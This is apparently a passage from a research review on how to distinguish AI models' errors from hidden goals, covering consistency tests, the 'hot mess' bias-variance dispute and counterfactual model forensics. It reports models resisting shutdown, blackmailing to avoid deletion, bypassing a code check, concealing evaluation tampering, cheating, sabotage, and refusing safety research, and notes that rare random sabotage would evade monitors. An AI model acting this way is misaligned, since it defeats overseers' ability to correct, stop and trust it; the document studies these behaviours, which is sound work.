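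Language models usually do well on the shopping test. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and coauthors in which GPT-3.5's average CCEI was above 0.997 for four kinds of decision, higher than people's in similar experiments. But the study used only two goods and few budgets, which makes the test easier to pass. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) ran 100 simulations per model on decisions about risk and sharing money. All four models, from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, scored well above simulated random choosers. Llama did worse than people on risk, and Qwen did better than people on sharing.

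Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models rejected dominated options, and their transitivity scores were perfect or nearly perfect. All of them avoided risk, though some much more than others. Yet moving an investment within the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change how much a model favoured it. These changes mostly affected the strength of a preference, so they altered the choice only when two options were nearly equal.

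In most such tests, the model doesn't have to carry out what it chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models do the task they picked. When models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones less often made circular choices, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation was −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favoured whichever option came in a certain position. For tasks taken from people's jobs, the correlation with such models excluded was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero.

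Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because a circle is incoherent whatever causes it, but the cause matters for telling errors from goals. A model that always takes the option listed first will contradict itself about the tasks when the order changes, though its choices are consistent if we allow it to care about the order.

The models were also consistent in ways their developers probably didn't intend. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they preferred the shorter version of a task more strongly when the task was tedious than when it was creative. An observer who assumes that a model's only goal is to be helpful would call these choices errors. The pattern held across so many models that random error can't explain it, although a trained habit might.

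In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that some models choose inconsistently because they switch between several rankings, each of which is consistent. They had seven models choose between the same pairs of options many times, varying the wording, order and labels. In dilemmas about a runaway car, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. For almost every model and task, such contradictions were larger than random noise around a single ranking could explain.

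A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking. GPT-OSS 20B needed an estimated 3.9 rankings in the car dilemmas, while Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one there but about three for judging jokes. A model might need several rankings because it has absorbed the values of many different writers, but it can also need them because it guesses in several faulty ways. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, needed about four to describe its answers on which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life, a question with one right answer. The method alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

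Beliefs can be inconsistent too. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to rain and a 60% probability to no rain. At those odds it would pay £1.20 for two bets that together always return £1. An unusual goal is a poor explanation for this, as long as the model is trying to report its beliefs. Andrews cites a 2025 test by Paleka and coauthors that found many such conflicts, even in models that reasoned at length before answering. Models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate, so an observer may be able to use consistency to learn something about a forecaster's skill before any of the events happen.

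*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Andrews also reports Wen's finding that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its purchases much less consistent.

### Why a very capable agent may pass

If we can notice that an agent's choices go in circles, a much more capable agent can probably notice it too. Its developers also have reason to fix this, since an agent that wastes money is worth less to them. Training that rewards good final results will also tend to penalise such choices. Andrews proposes training models on the tests directly, for example by penalising a model according to how far its CCEI falls below 1. A model trained this way could pass the tests with any goal, including a terrible one.

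Consistency tests catch an agent's errors only when they conflict with its other choices. If the fruit buyer wrongly believes that pears contain twice as many vitamins as apples, it will buy too many pears every week, but its purchases will satisfy GARP. KataGo made the same kind of error when it misjudged its rings of stones and lost them. A ranking of outcomes with winning at the top fits the games it lost this way as well as the ones it won.

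When an otherwise consistent agent breaks a rule, the likely explanation again depends on how competent the observer thinks the agent is. The more capable the agent, the more likely it is that the observer has treated two outcomes as the same when the agent had a reason to distinguish them, as with the lorries on Tuesdays.

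## Repeated trials: scattered failures and consistent ones

Consistency tests compare what an agent does in different situations, but with an AI system, an observer can often repeat the same situation many times. A goal should push the agent's failures in the same direction each time, while noise should scatter them. Suppose the warehouse manager gives the same records to ten copies of the agent. If nine drop the cheapest supplier, something in the agent or the records favours that choice. If the copies all drop different suppliers, it's hard to think of a goal they could share.

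### Bias and variance

Statisticians measure this by splitting an agent's error in two. *Bias* is the gap between its average answer and the target. *Variance* measures how widely its answers spread around that average. With squared errors,

average error = bias² + variance.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this split to ask whether AI models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. At 0, the model fails the same way every time, and at 1, all of its error comes from variance.

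Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times, choosing the right answer, A, twice and B eight times. If we write each answer as a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, the average answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0) and the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared bias is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. A wrong answer has a squared error of 2 and a right one has a squared error of 0, so the average error is 1.6. The variance is the remaining 0.32, and the error-incoherence is 0.32/1.6, or 20%.

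| Ten answers (A is right) | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A twice, B eight times | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| A twice, B and C three times each, D twice | 1.60 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 46% |
| A eight times, B twice | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |

The models in the second and third rows are wrong equally often, but the third scores higher because its wrong answers scatter. The answers of the model in the last row vary exactly as much as those of the model in the second, yet its score is four times as high because it is usually right. If a model gives only two different answers to a question and one of them is right, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of its answers that are right.

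### Longer reasoning and more scatter

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all well behind today's best. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes the effect of those changes.

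The researchers grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the model's error when it reasoned longer or took more actions. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. The researchers therefore split each question's attempts at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. This comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scatter. On some questions, a short argument may lead to only one wrong answer, while longer arguments can lead to several.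 A model may also reason for longer on attempts where it is already confused. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest group it stayed level or rose with model size, and the results were noisy. Error-incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

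In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

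However, these weren't repeated trials, because the networks always picked the most likely next symbol, and a second run from the same point would have followed the same path. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points, so a network that consistently went wrong in one part of the bowl would still add to it.

The researchers also averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. For the model in the table that chose B eight times out of ten, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.32 to 0.01 and leave the squared bias at 1.28. An observer can therefore use averaging to isolate the consistent part of an error. Averaging is less useful for preventing errors in the world, because an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

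### The dispute over the measure

The share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't measure how often the model fails. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes hardly any errors, and RobertM sees no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

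Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed about the broken model but thought a model whose errors were mostly variance was much safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. In reply to the charge that the paper ignores AI systems that hide their aims, Sohl-Dickstein wrote that such a schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures". That is true only of failures during the test. A system that behaved well while researchers were measuring it would add nothing to the measured bias, and its ordinary slips would make it look like a hot mess.

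In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a technical problem that is worse for the claim about size. The Hot Mess paper's main results use a version of the split based on logarithms of probabilities. When each attempt is a single letter, this version's "average" answer is almost exactly the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias vanishes and the whole error counts as variance. In made-up examples with nine attempts at a three-option question, variance's share of the error was 1.000 for a model that was right eight times and 0.125 for a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times.

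Over a set of questions, the score is roughly

answers that differ from the model's usual answer ÷ wrong answers.

Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to 50 of them and gets each of the others right seven times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer 150 times and is wrong 650 times, so its score is 150/650, or 23%. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to 10 questions and gets each of the other 90 right nine times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer 90 times and is wrong 190 times, so its score is 90/190, or 47%. The larger model's score is about twice as high, even though it is more consistent.

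Graham and colleagues reanalysed the paper's data on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, using four other measures. These included how often two attempts at a question disagreed and how often a model got a question wrong that it usually got right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The larger models were therefore more consistent even on hard questions. Where their error-incoherence rose, it rose because their consistent errors fell faster than their scattered ones.

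The finding about reasoning length holds up better. Models are less accurate on questions they reason about for longer, and lower accuracy tends to lower the score, but the score rose. In the paper's main results, Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models also gave a probability for each option, which avoids the most serious part of the problem.

The score has a different weakness for the software repairs, because the researchers recorded only whether the code passed each automatic test. If an agent failed a test 30 times because of 30 different bugs, they would count those failures as pure bias.

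Variance can also lump together failures that have little in common. An agent may forget an instruction during a long task, skip a check on some attempts, or interpret an ambiguous request differently from one trial to the next. Each of these scatters its results, and an observer who sees only the scatter can't tell which one to fix.

In a reply to RobertM, one of the paper's authors accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had rushed. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues refer to "error incoherence" and acknowledge that their method limits what they can measure about hidden objectives. However, the ICLR conference abstract of *The Hot Mess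 of AI* still suggests a future in which AIs sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Data on multiple-choice questions and software tests only weakly support this forecast about goals.

### Later models

Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 short questions meant to have one clear reading and an answer that matters, such as whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. The 16 standard models averaged 1.06 positions per question, and each gave a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

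Models that researchers had trained to misbehave were much less consistent. One that had learned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Other researchers use such models to study what a misaligned AI would do, but this one doesn't seem to have a stable goal to study. It had also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so some of the scatter may come from reduced ability. Graham and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't prove a model is coherent, and that their questions may favour standard models because developers train them to give firm answers on such subjects.

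Agents still vary on longer tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results changed on 18% of them for GPT-Sol and 46% for Claude Sonnet. Repeat runs tended to do worse on tasks the benchmark had recorded as successes and better on those it had recorded as failures, so the changes almost cancelled out in the average score. An observer who investigates only an agent's worst run may therefore be trying to explain a result that won't happen again.

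### Consistent failures without a goal

Hägele and colleagues associate consistent failure with pursuit of the wrong goal, but RobertM objects that a model may also fail consistently because it lacks an ability. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment stopped making progress once they lost the path, and no one thinks stopping there was their goal.

Later models fail in this way too. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models that can read images to follow tangled paths and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Chance can't explain this, because there are so many possible sequences. A goal probably doesn't explain it either, because it's hard to see what a model would gain from reporting one particular wrong sequence.

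When a model fails a question repeatedly, it matters which wrong answers it gives. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, gave models two versions of each question's documents. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. For GPT-5.5 the ratio was 6.8. *MortarBench* takes a high ratio as a sign of "consistent false belief" rather than random guessing, but random errors can also produce a high ratio when some questions are harder than others. For example, a model that guesses with a 50% chance of success on a tenth of the questions and makes random slips on 1% of the rest would have a ratio of about 12 without any false beliefs.

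Some consistent errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) asked models for estimates about US census areas and the smaller areas inside them. The two sets of estimates should have been compatible, but they weren't, even after the researchers averaged repeated answers. In simulations, no model with compatible underlying estimates and the same amount of random variation produced as large a mismatch. This is strong evidence of a fixed error, since few goals would require incompatible estimates.

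### Whose target?

Most repeated trials need an answer key, which the observer has to supply. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets because "bias is only defined relative to a target". They also assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes. The physicists' audit in the first section found many faulty keys, and a model that is right every time will show pure bias when scored against one.

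The choice of target can reverse the result even when the copies' decisions stay the same. In the warehouse, nine of the ten copies dropped the cheapest supplier. If the manager thinks keeping the supplier was right, only one copy was correct, and by the rule for two answers 10% of the error is variance. The agent then looks like a consistent optimiser of the wrong goal. If dropping the supplier was right because it was about to go bankrupt, 90% of the error is variance, and the agent looks competent, with occasional lapses.

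Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the gap between the agent's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They expect the second gap to account for most of the bias as models improve, if developers choose poor objectives. But the first gap can still come from either a different goal learned in training or a fixed blind spot. Observers could attribute KataGo's repeated losses of its rings to either one if they didn't also have its forecasts and information about its training. Copies of a program share its blind spots, so after a few dozen runs another identical failure adds very little evidence.

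Scatter doesn't rule out a goal either. An agent with a firm goal may reach it by different routes, which is why *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the consistency of an agent's results separately from the consistency of its actions. An agent's choices may also vary because it has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues describe research in which models had to choose between saving people of different nationalities, and their answers varied. When other researchers offered GPT-4o a neutral option, it took that option in every comparison. AlphaGo's choice between two moves that were both certain to win could have varied in the same way.

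Choosing at random is sometimes the best way to pursue a goal. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any predictable pattern, so a perfect player picks at random, playing each move a third of the time. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*. An observer who believed that paper was always the right move would count two thirds of the perfect player's moves as errors and attribute half of the total error to variance. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, designed a game for language models in which the best strategy is to be as unpredictable as possible.

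An agent that wanted to avoid detection would have a similar reason to randomise. If it sabotaged one run in a thousand, chosen at random, an observer who watched 30 runs would have about a 3% chance of seeing a sabotaged run. Even if the observer saw one, a single bad run among many good ones would look just like noise.

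## Experiments that change the agent's situation

To find out why most copies of the warehouse agent dropped the cheapest supplier, the manager can change one thing and run the copies again. Researchers call this a *counterfactual test*.

If an agent's error comes from confusion, the agent should make it less often once someone clarifies the instruction or supplies the missing fact. An agent pursuing a goal should keep acting the same way after such a clarification, but should change its behavior when the act starts to serve that goal better or worse.

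| Why the agent dropped the supplier | Manager replaces a smudged invoice | Manager proves the supplier is solvent | Manager takes a rival supplier off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misread the invoice | Keeps the supplier | Drops it | Drops it |
| It expected a bankruptcy | Drops it | Keeps the supplier | Drops it |
| It wanted to favour the rival | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps the supplier |
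| It has a blind spot about suppliers | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |

A blind spot persists through every change in the table, so persistence alone doesn't show that an agent has an unusual goal. It is better evidence of a goal if a behaviour stops when it no longer serves that goal. Amin and Singh inferred goals in a similar way by moving the walls of a grid, but they could assume that the agent made no errors.

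An agent can also stop pursuing a goal when given a clear instruction, if it cares more about obeying. Suppose an observer thinks confusion and a hidden goal are equally likely, and that a clear instruction would stop a confused agent 95% of the time. If the instruction would stop an agent with the hidden goal only 5% of the time, seeing the behaviour stop raises the probability of confusion from 50% to 95%. If the goal is weak and the instruction would stop that agent 80% of the time, the same result raises the probability of confusion only to 54%.

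### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, reported that some language models interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down. The models were partway through a set of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would trigger the shutdown. Some interfered even when the instructions told them to allow the shutdown.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown to finish their task. Some did so up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, and on where it appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction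 when it was in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

A model may resist shutdown because its instructions conflict, which an observer could easily mistake for a wish to survive. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a shutdown test and read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it decided what to do. The model had two conflicting instructions, to finish a set of problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear priority between them. The team then varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

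| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

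The 7% figure overstates how common resistance was, because the team counted any other action as a failure, including handing in answers early. The clearer instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with no failures in 500 runs. Zero failures in 1,000 runs means the true rate is probably below 0.3%, and zero in 500 means it is probably below 0.6%.

Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. I find the last row of the table the most convincing evidence for this. Shutdown ends the model's run whether or not it has finished its maths, so a strong survival drive should have caused some resistance there too.

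The threat to wipe the model is weaker evidence. The team reports it only with the clearest instruction, which had already brought compliance to 100%, so a mild preference for survival could be present without showing in the results. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been more informative, because the rate had room to fall. The team accepts that a mild preference is possible and that resistance might return in a different version of the test.

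Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions and found that they reduced resistance without eliminating it. The DeepMind team ran Palisade's wording in its own test and found it less effective than the DeepMind wording. Palisade replied that some models still resisted even when told that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions. In February 2026, Palisade demonstrated shutdown resistance on a robot, and in simulated trials explicit instructions again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

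The DeepMind team tested three models, so its result can't explain every case among the thirteen models Palisade tested. An instruction not to interfere is hard to misunderstand, but it doesn't specify what should happen to the unfinished task.

Palisade and DeepMind disagree less than their headlines suggest. The DeepMind experiments count against a general survival drive, but Palisade's researchers say they never attributed the behaviour to one. They say models resist largely in order to complete the task.

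### Does a fix explain the behaviour?

Readers of the DeepMind report raised a harder objection. Most goals are more difficult to achieve once the agent is switched off, so a capable agent has a reason to avoid shutdown almost whatever it wants. Today's models also give great weight to explicit instructions, and one reader argued that a clear instruction may outweigh this reason without removing it. The reason would then still affect behaviour that the instruction doesn't mention. The reader also expected it to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

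One of the researchers answered that a model may avoid shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task, or because training has given it a general drive to keep running. We'd expect these results from the task alone, so they add no evidence for the general drive. The difference matters because, if a model takes its goals from its instructions, developers can tell it that allowing shutdown always comes first. That may not work on a model that brings its own goal to every task.

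The reader replied that the danger is much the same if a model works out afresh in each session that shutdown would get in its way. I think the researcher is right about what this experiment shows, but the reader is also right that it gives little reassurance about other situations.

Another reader doubted that the instructions had been unclear, arguing that if a teacher gives you a quiz and tells you to let anyone who asks take your pen, you don't hide the pen. The researchers instead compared the test to an escape room where a voice warns you that picking up the key will end the game early, and you might well suspect that the real puzzle is to get the key anyway.

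Without advance warning, 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply included text questioning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the warning, 89% did. But far fewer runs failed with the warning, so runs that both failed and included this question fell from about 31% to 14% of all runs.

The more general complaint is that researchers can remove almost any behaviour if they try enough changes. If each of 20 irrelevant edits has a 10% chance of stopping a behaviour by luck, the chance that at least one will stop it is 88%. Palisade's researchers make this point, and accept that it applies to alarming results as well. Someone who tries hundreds of set-ups will probably find one where a model does something shocking. They say, however, that they found shutdown resistance on about their second attempt.

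The DeepMind team replies that it never offered the new wording as a general fix. One of the researchers called it a "sticking plaster". The team used it to find out which features of this test strongly affected the result. They wrote it to address the conflict they had seen in the model's reasoning, then tried it unchanged on two OpenAI models. A fix that researchers predict from an explanation is much better evidence for that explanation than one they find by trial and error.

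### A model that avoided tedious work

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda from the DeepMind team, apply this approach, which they call *model forensics*, to a wider range of behaviour. The 2026 paper *Model Incrimination* describes investigations in six test environments where models do something worrying. The researchers first read a model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then change the environment to test them. Nobody knows the true reason for the behaviour, so they look for several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

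*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a companion essay to the paper, describes a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers asked Kimi to add an automatic check for code that uses the wrong kind of data to a software project, and then save its changes. The project already contained a great many of these errors, so the new check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions by working around the check. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs, often after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

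The researchers first asked whether Kimi was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it should take the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors shrank. If it believed it wasn't supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes say so when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

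These results make a misunderstanding unlikely, but they don't quite establish laziness. A long list of errors also makes a task harder to finish, and an agent with limited time or memory might sensibly look for a quicker way to finish it. Kimi, giving an outside opinion, never recommended leaving the errors alone, which is evidence against that explanation, though giving such advice takes a model no effort.

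The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, including one option too narrow to reveal the workaround. If Kimi were trying to hide the workaround, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing all the errors. They never saw this, and concluded that Kimi was really lazy but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

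This conclusion is tentative, because Kimi may have suspected a test, failed to see what the choice of review meant, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. Also, if Kimi used a workaround in 13% of runs, 100 runs would produce only about 13 workarounds. Even if none of those led to concealment, the true rate of concealment after a workaround could still be as high as 20%.

### Motives nobody expected

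These experiments sometimes reveal a goal that an observer would be unlikely to guess. In a test that Singh and Kroiz designed, a model finds a note in which an earlier copy of itself explains that it made an evaluation too easy because it objected to the use of AI in autonomous weapons. The researchers later ask the model whether it noticed anything suspicious. DeepSeek R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs.

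R1 apparently concealed the tampering to be consistent with what it took to be its own past behaviour, rather than because it too objected to the weapons. When the researchers attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing employee, R1 concealed it only 7.4% of the time, although the weapons were the same. Other models' concealment rates fell by at most half.

The researchers also found evidence against two simpler explanations. One is that R1 interpreted the question as not covering the note, but it kept quiet in only 1 of 86 runs when the earlier copy had tampered with the evaluation just for fun. The other is that R1 trusted its own copy more than the employee, but it expressed doubts about the note at similar rates, 12.2% for the copy and 16.6% for the employee.

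This seems to be good evidence of a motive, though the motive seems fragile. Concealment became much less common when the researchers removed a line from the earlier copy expressing hope that the reader would understand. A goal that depends so heavily on one sentence may not affect what the model does elsewhere.

### Harmless explanations for alarming behaviour

The forensics researchers want an alarming act to be investigated before anyone draws a conclusion from it. If an AI agent deletes the code that monitors it because it was trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that asks for permission before destructive commands should prevent a repeat. An agent that deleted the code to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which a closer look produced a less worrying explanation.

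In several of these cases, the model had misjudged its situation. Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after researchers fed it fake defamatory stories about Anthropic, its developer. It seems to have taken the stories for a *prompt injection* (text planted to hijack a model), which it had been trained to ignore. Models in the Claude 4.5 family were oddly unwilling to help with certain kinds of safety research. When Anthropic looked into similar refusals by a later model, it found that the model may have taken the requests for attempts to trick it. Gemini 3 Pro was given a rule about which tool to use and broke it when that tool stopped working. It followed the rule once the instructions covered that possibility.

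Other cases depended on small features of the test. Claude Opus 4.1 often blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The prompt included a line instructing the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that line, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. So the line caused most of the blackmail, but it doesn't explain the remaining 18%.

I'm less sure what some of the other experiments show. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help another model solve maths problems, and it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when it had to note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers took the copying for poor judgement. But the model can also infer from this requirement that somebody objects to copying and is looking for it. A model that wanted a high score and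 didn't want to get caught would stop as well.

Not every explanation on the list is comforting. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos took overly aggressive actions because its drive to complete the user's task outweighed the risks. Such a model has no secret aim, but it can still do harm, such as damaging someone's files.

We also can't estimate from the ten cases how often alarming behaviour is harmless, because the researchers chose them to show that it can be. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) offers a broader sample. It tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave the models an incentive for sabotage, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. The paper attributes many of these cases to "overeagerness", in which a model immersed itself in a role or pursued its task too hard. Making the simulations more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended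 to bring sabotage close to zero.

If a clearer instruction doesn't change an agent's behavior, that doesn't prove the agent has a serious goal either. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and researchers found it very hard to stop this by changing the prompt. But the vast majority of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. It may have treated the rules as unimportant when breaking them wouldn't make anyone lose.

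### One change, several effects

Counterfactual tests are easy to run but hard to run well, because a change meant to remove one motive can introduce another. In one investigation, Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number using unreliable hints. It cheated 76.8% of the time when the researchers presented the task as an evaluation, and 56.5% when they presented it as a casual game. The drop suggests that the pressure of an evaluation caused about a quarter of the cheating, but this may be an underestimate, because the casual version also led the model to look for a hidden trick, which gave it a new reason to cheat.

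One factor can also hide the effect of another. Singh and Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. While reading the company's files, the model learned that the main customer used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It told the investors about this in 65% of runs.

| What the researchers changed | Runs in which the model told the investors |
|---|---|
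| Nothing | 65% |
| Replaced the surveillance with a routine matter | 0% |
| Removed the ethical concerns | 35% |
| Stated that investors faced no financial harm | 54% |
| Stated that the company's work was legal | 56% |
| Moved the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Removed several of the main concerns, still in Myanmar | 19% |
| Removed the same concerns and moved the company to Sweden | 3% |

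An observer who changed only the country in the original version would probably conclude that the country didn't matter. But with most of the other concerns removed, the same change cut the rate at which the model spoke up from 19% to 3%. The odds that it would speak up fell by about 23% in the original version and by 87% in the reduced one, so the difference isn't just because small numbers have less room to fall.

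The ethical concerns had the largest effect of any single change, but the recipient also mattered. Kimi K2.5 spoke up in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. An agent that simply objected to surveillance should speak up whoever it is writing to. Kimi K2.5 seems to have aimed mostly to inform people who were about to make a financial decision without knowing the facts. In its explanations, it mentioned protecting investors and the law more often than ethics, so those explanations would have been a poor guide to which factor mattered most.

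A change may also fail to do what the researchers intended. Palisade and the DeepMind team both tried to make the shutdown instruction clear, but their wordings had different effects. If the agent behaves the same after a change, the hypothesis may be wrong or the change may have been too weak. The forensics researchers therefore advise drawing few conclusions from a failed prediction unless a control shows that the experiment could have detected the effect.

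The hardest confound is that the model may know it is being tested. Singh and Kroiz distinguish a model that notices something artificial about its surroundings from one that works out what the researchers are measuring and adjusts its behaviour. In the email experiment, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs and behaved almost identically in those runs as in the others. This suggests that the suspicions it wrote down had little effect on its behaviour, but doesn't rule out an effect from suspicions it didn't write down.

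A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Researchers have seen Gemini models recognise that a scenario was testing for a particular misdeed and then commit it, apparently because they thought the scenario called for it. This could be why greater realism reduced sabotage in the simulated jobs. Models can also fail to recognise that a situation is real. Anthropic found that its models had disregarded evidence that they were operating on the real internet.

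### Do explanations predict what happens next?

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what a model will do after a change. In one of their examples, Google's Gemma 3 described a short program that picks random numbers. The program has two inputs named "max" and "min", but its formula doesn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it picks a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, or made a similar mistake, in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this kind of mistake in only 1 of 30.

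This is about as clear a case of error as counterfactual tests can provide. The new names didn't change what the program did, and it's hard to think of a goal that would make Gemma misreport the range only under the old names.

The researchers automated such investigations. Their system samples a model's answers to many prompts, has a second model pick out unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, for about $1 to $2 in total. They rely only on the measured effect of each edit and don't treat the resulting explanations as true, because many probably miss part of the cause. They also discarded experiments that altered several things at once, and cases where a trivial rewording changed the answer for no apparent reason, such as a character in a story becoming Anna instead of Sarah.

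They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve Opus's predictions. The tools usually detected both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. Such a link appeared in one tool's descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

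Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, had special access to their own reasons. They trained each model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The researchers also trained models to give full explanations, but these explanations contained confident details that were often wrong, so they helped weak predictors and misled strong ones. A far more capable agent might know itself better, but these results give an observer no reason to assume that it does.

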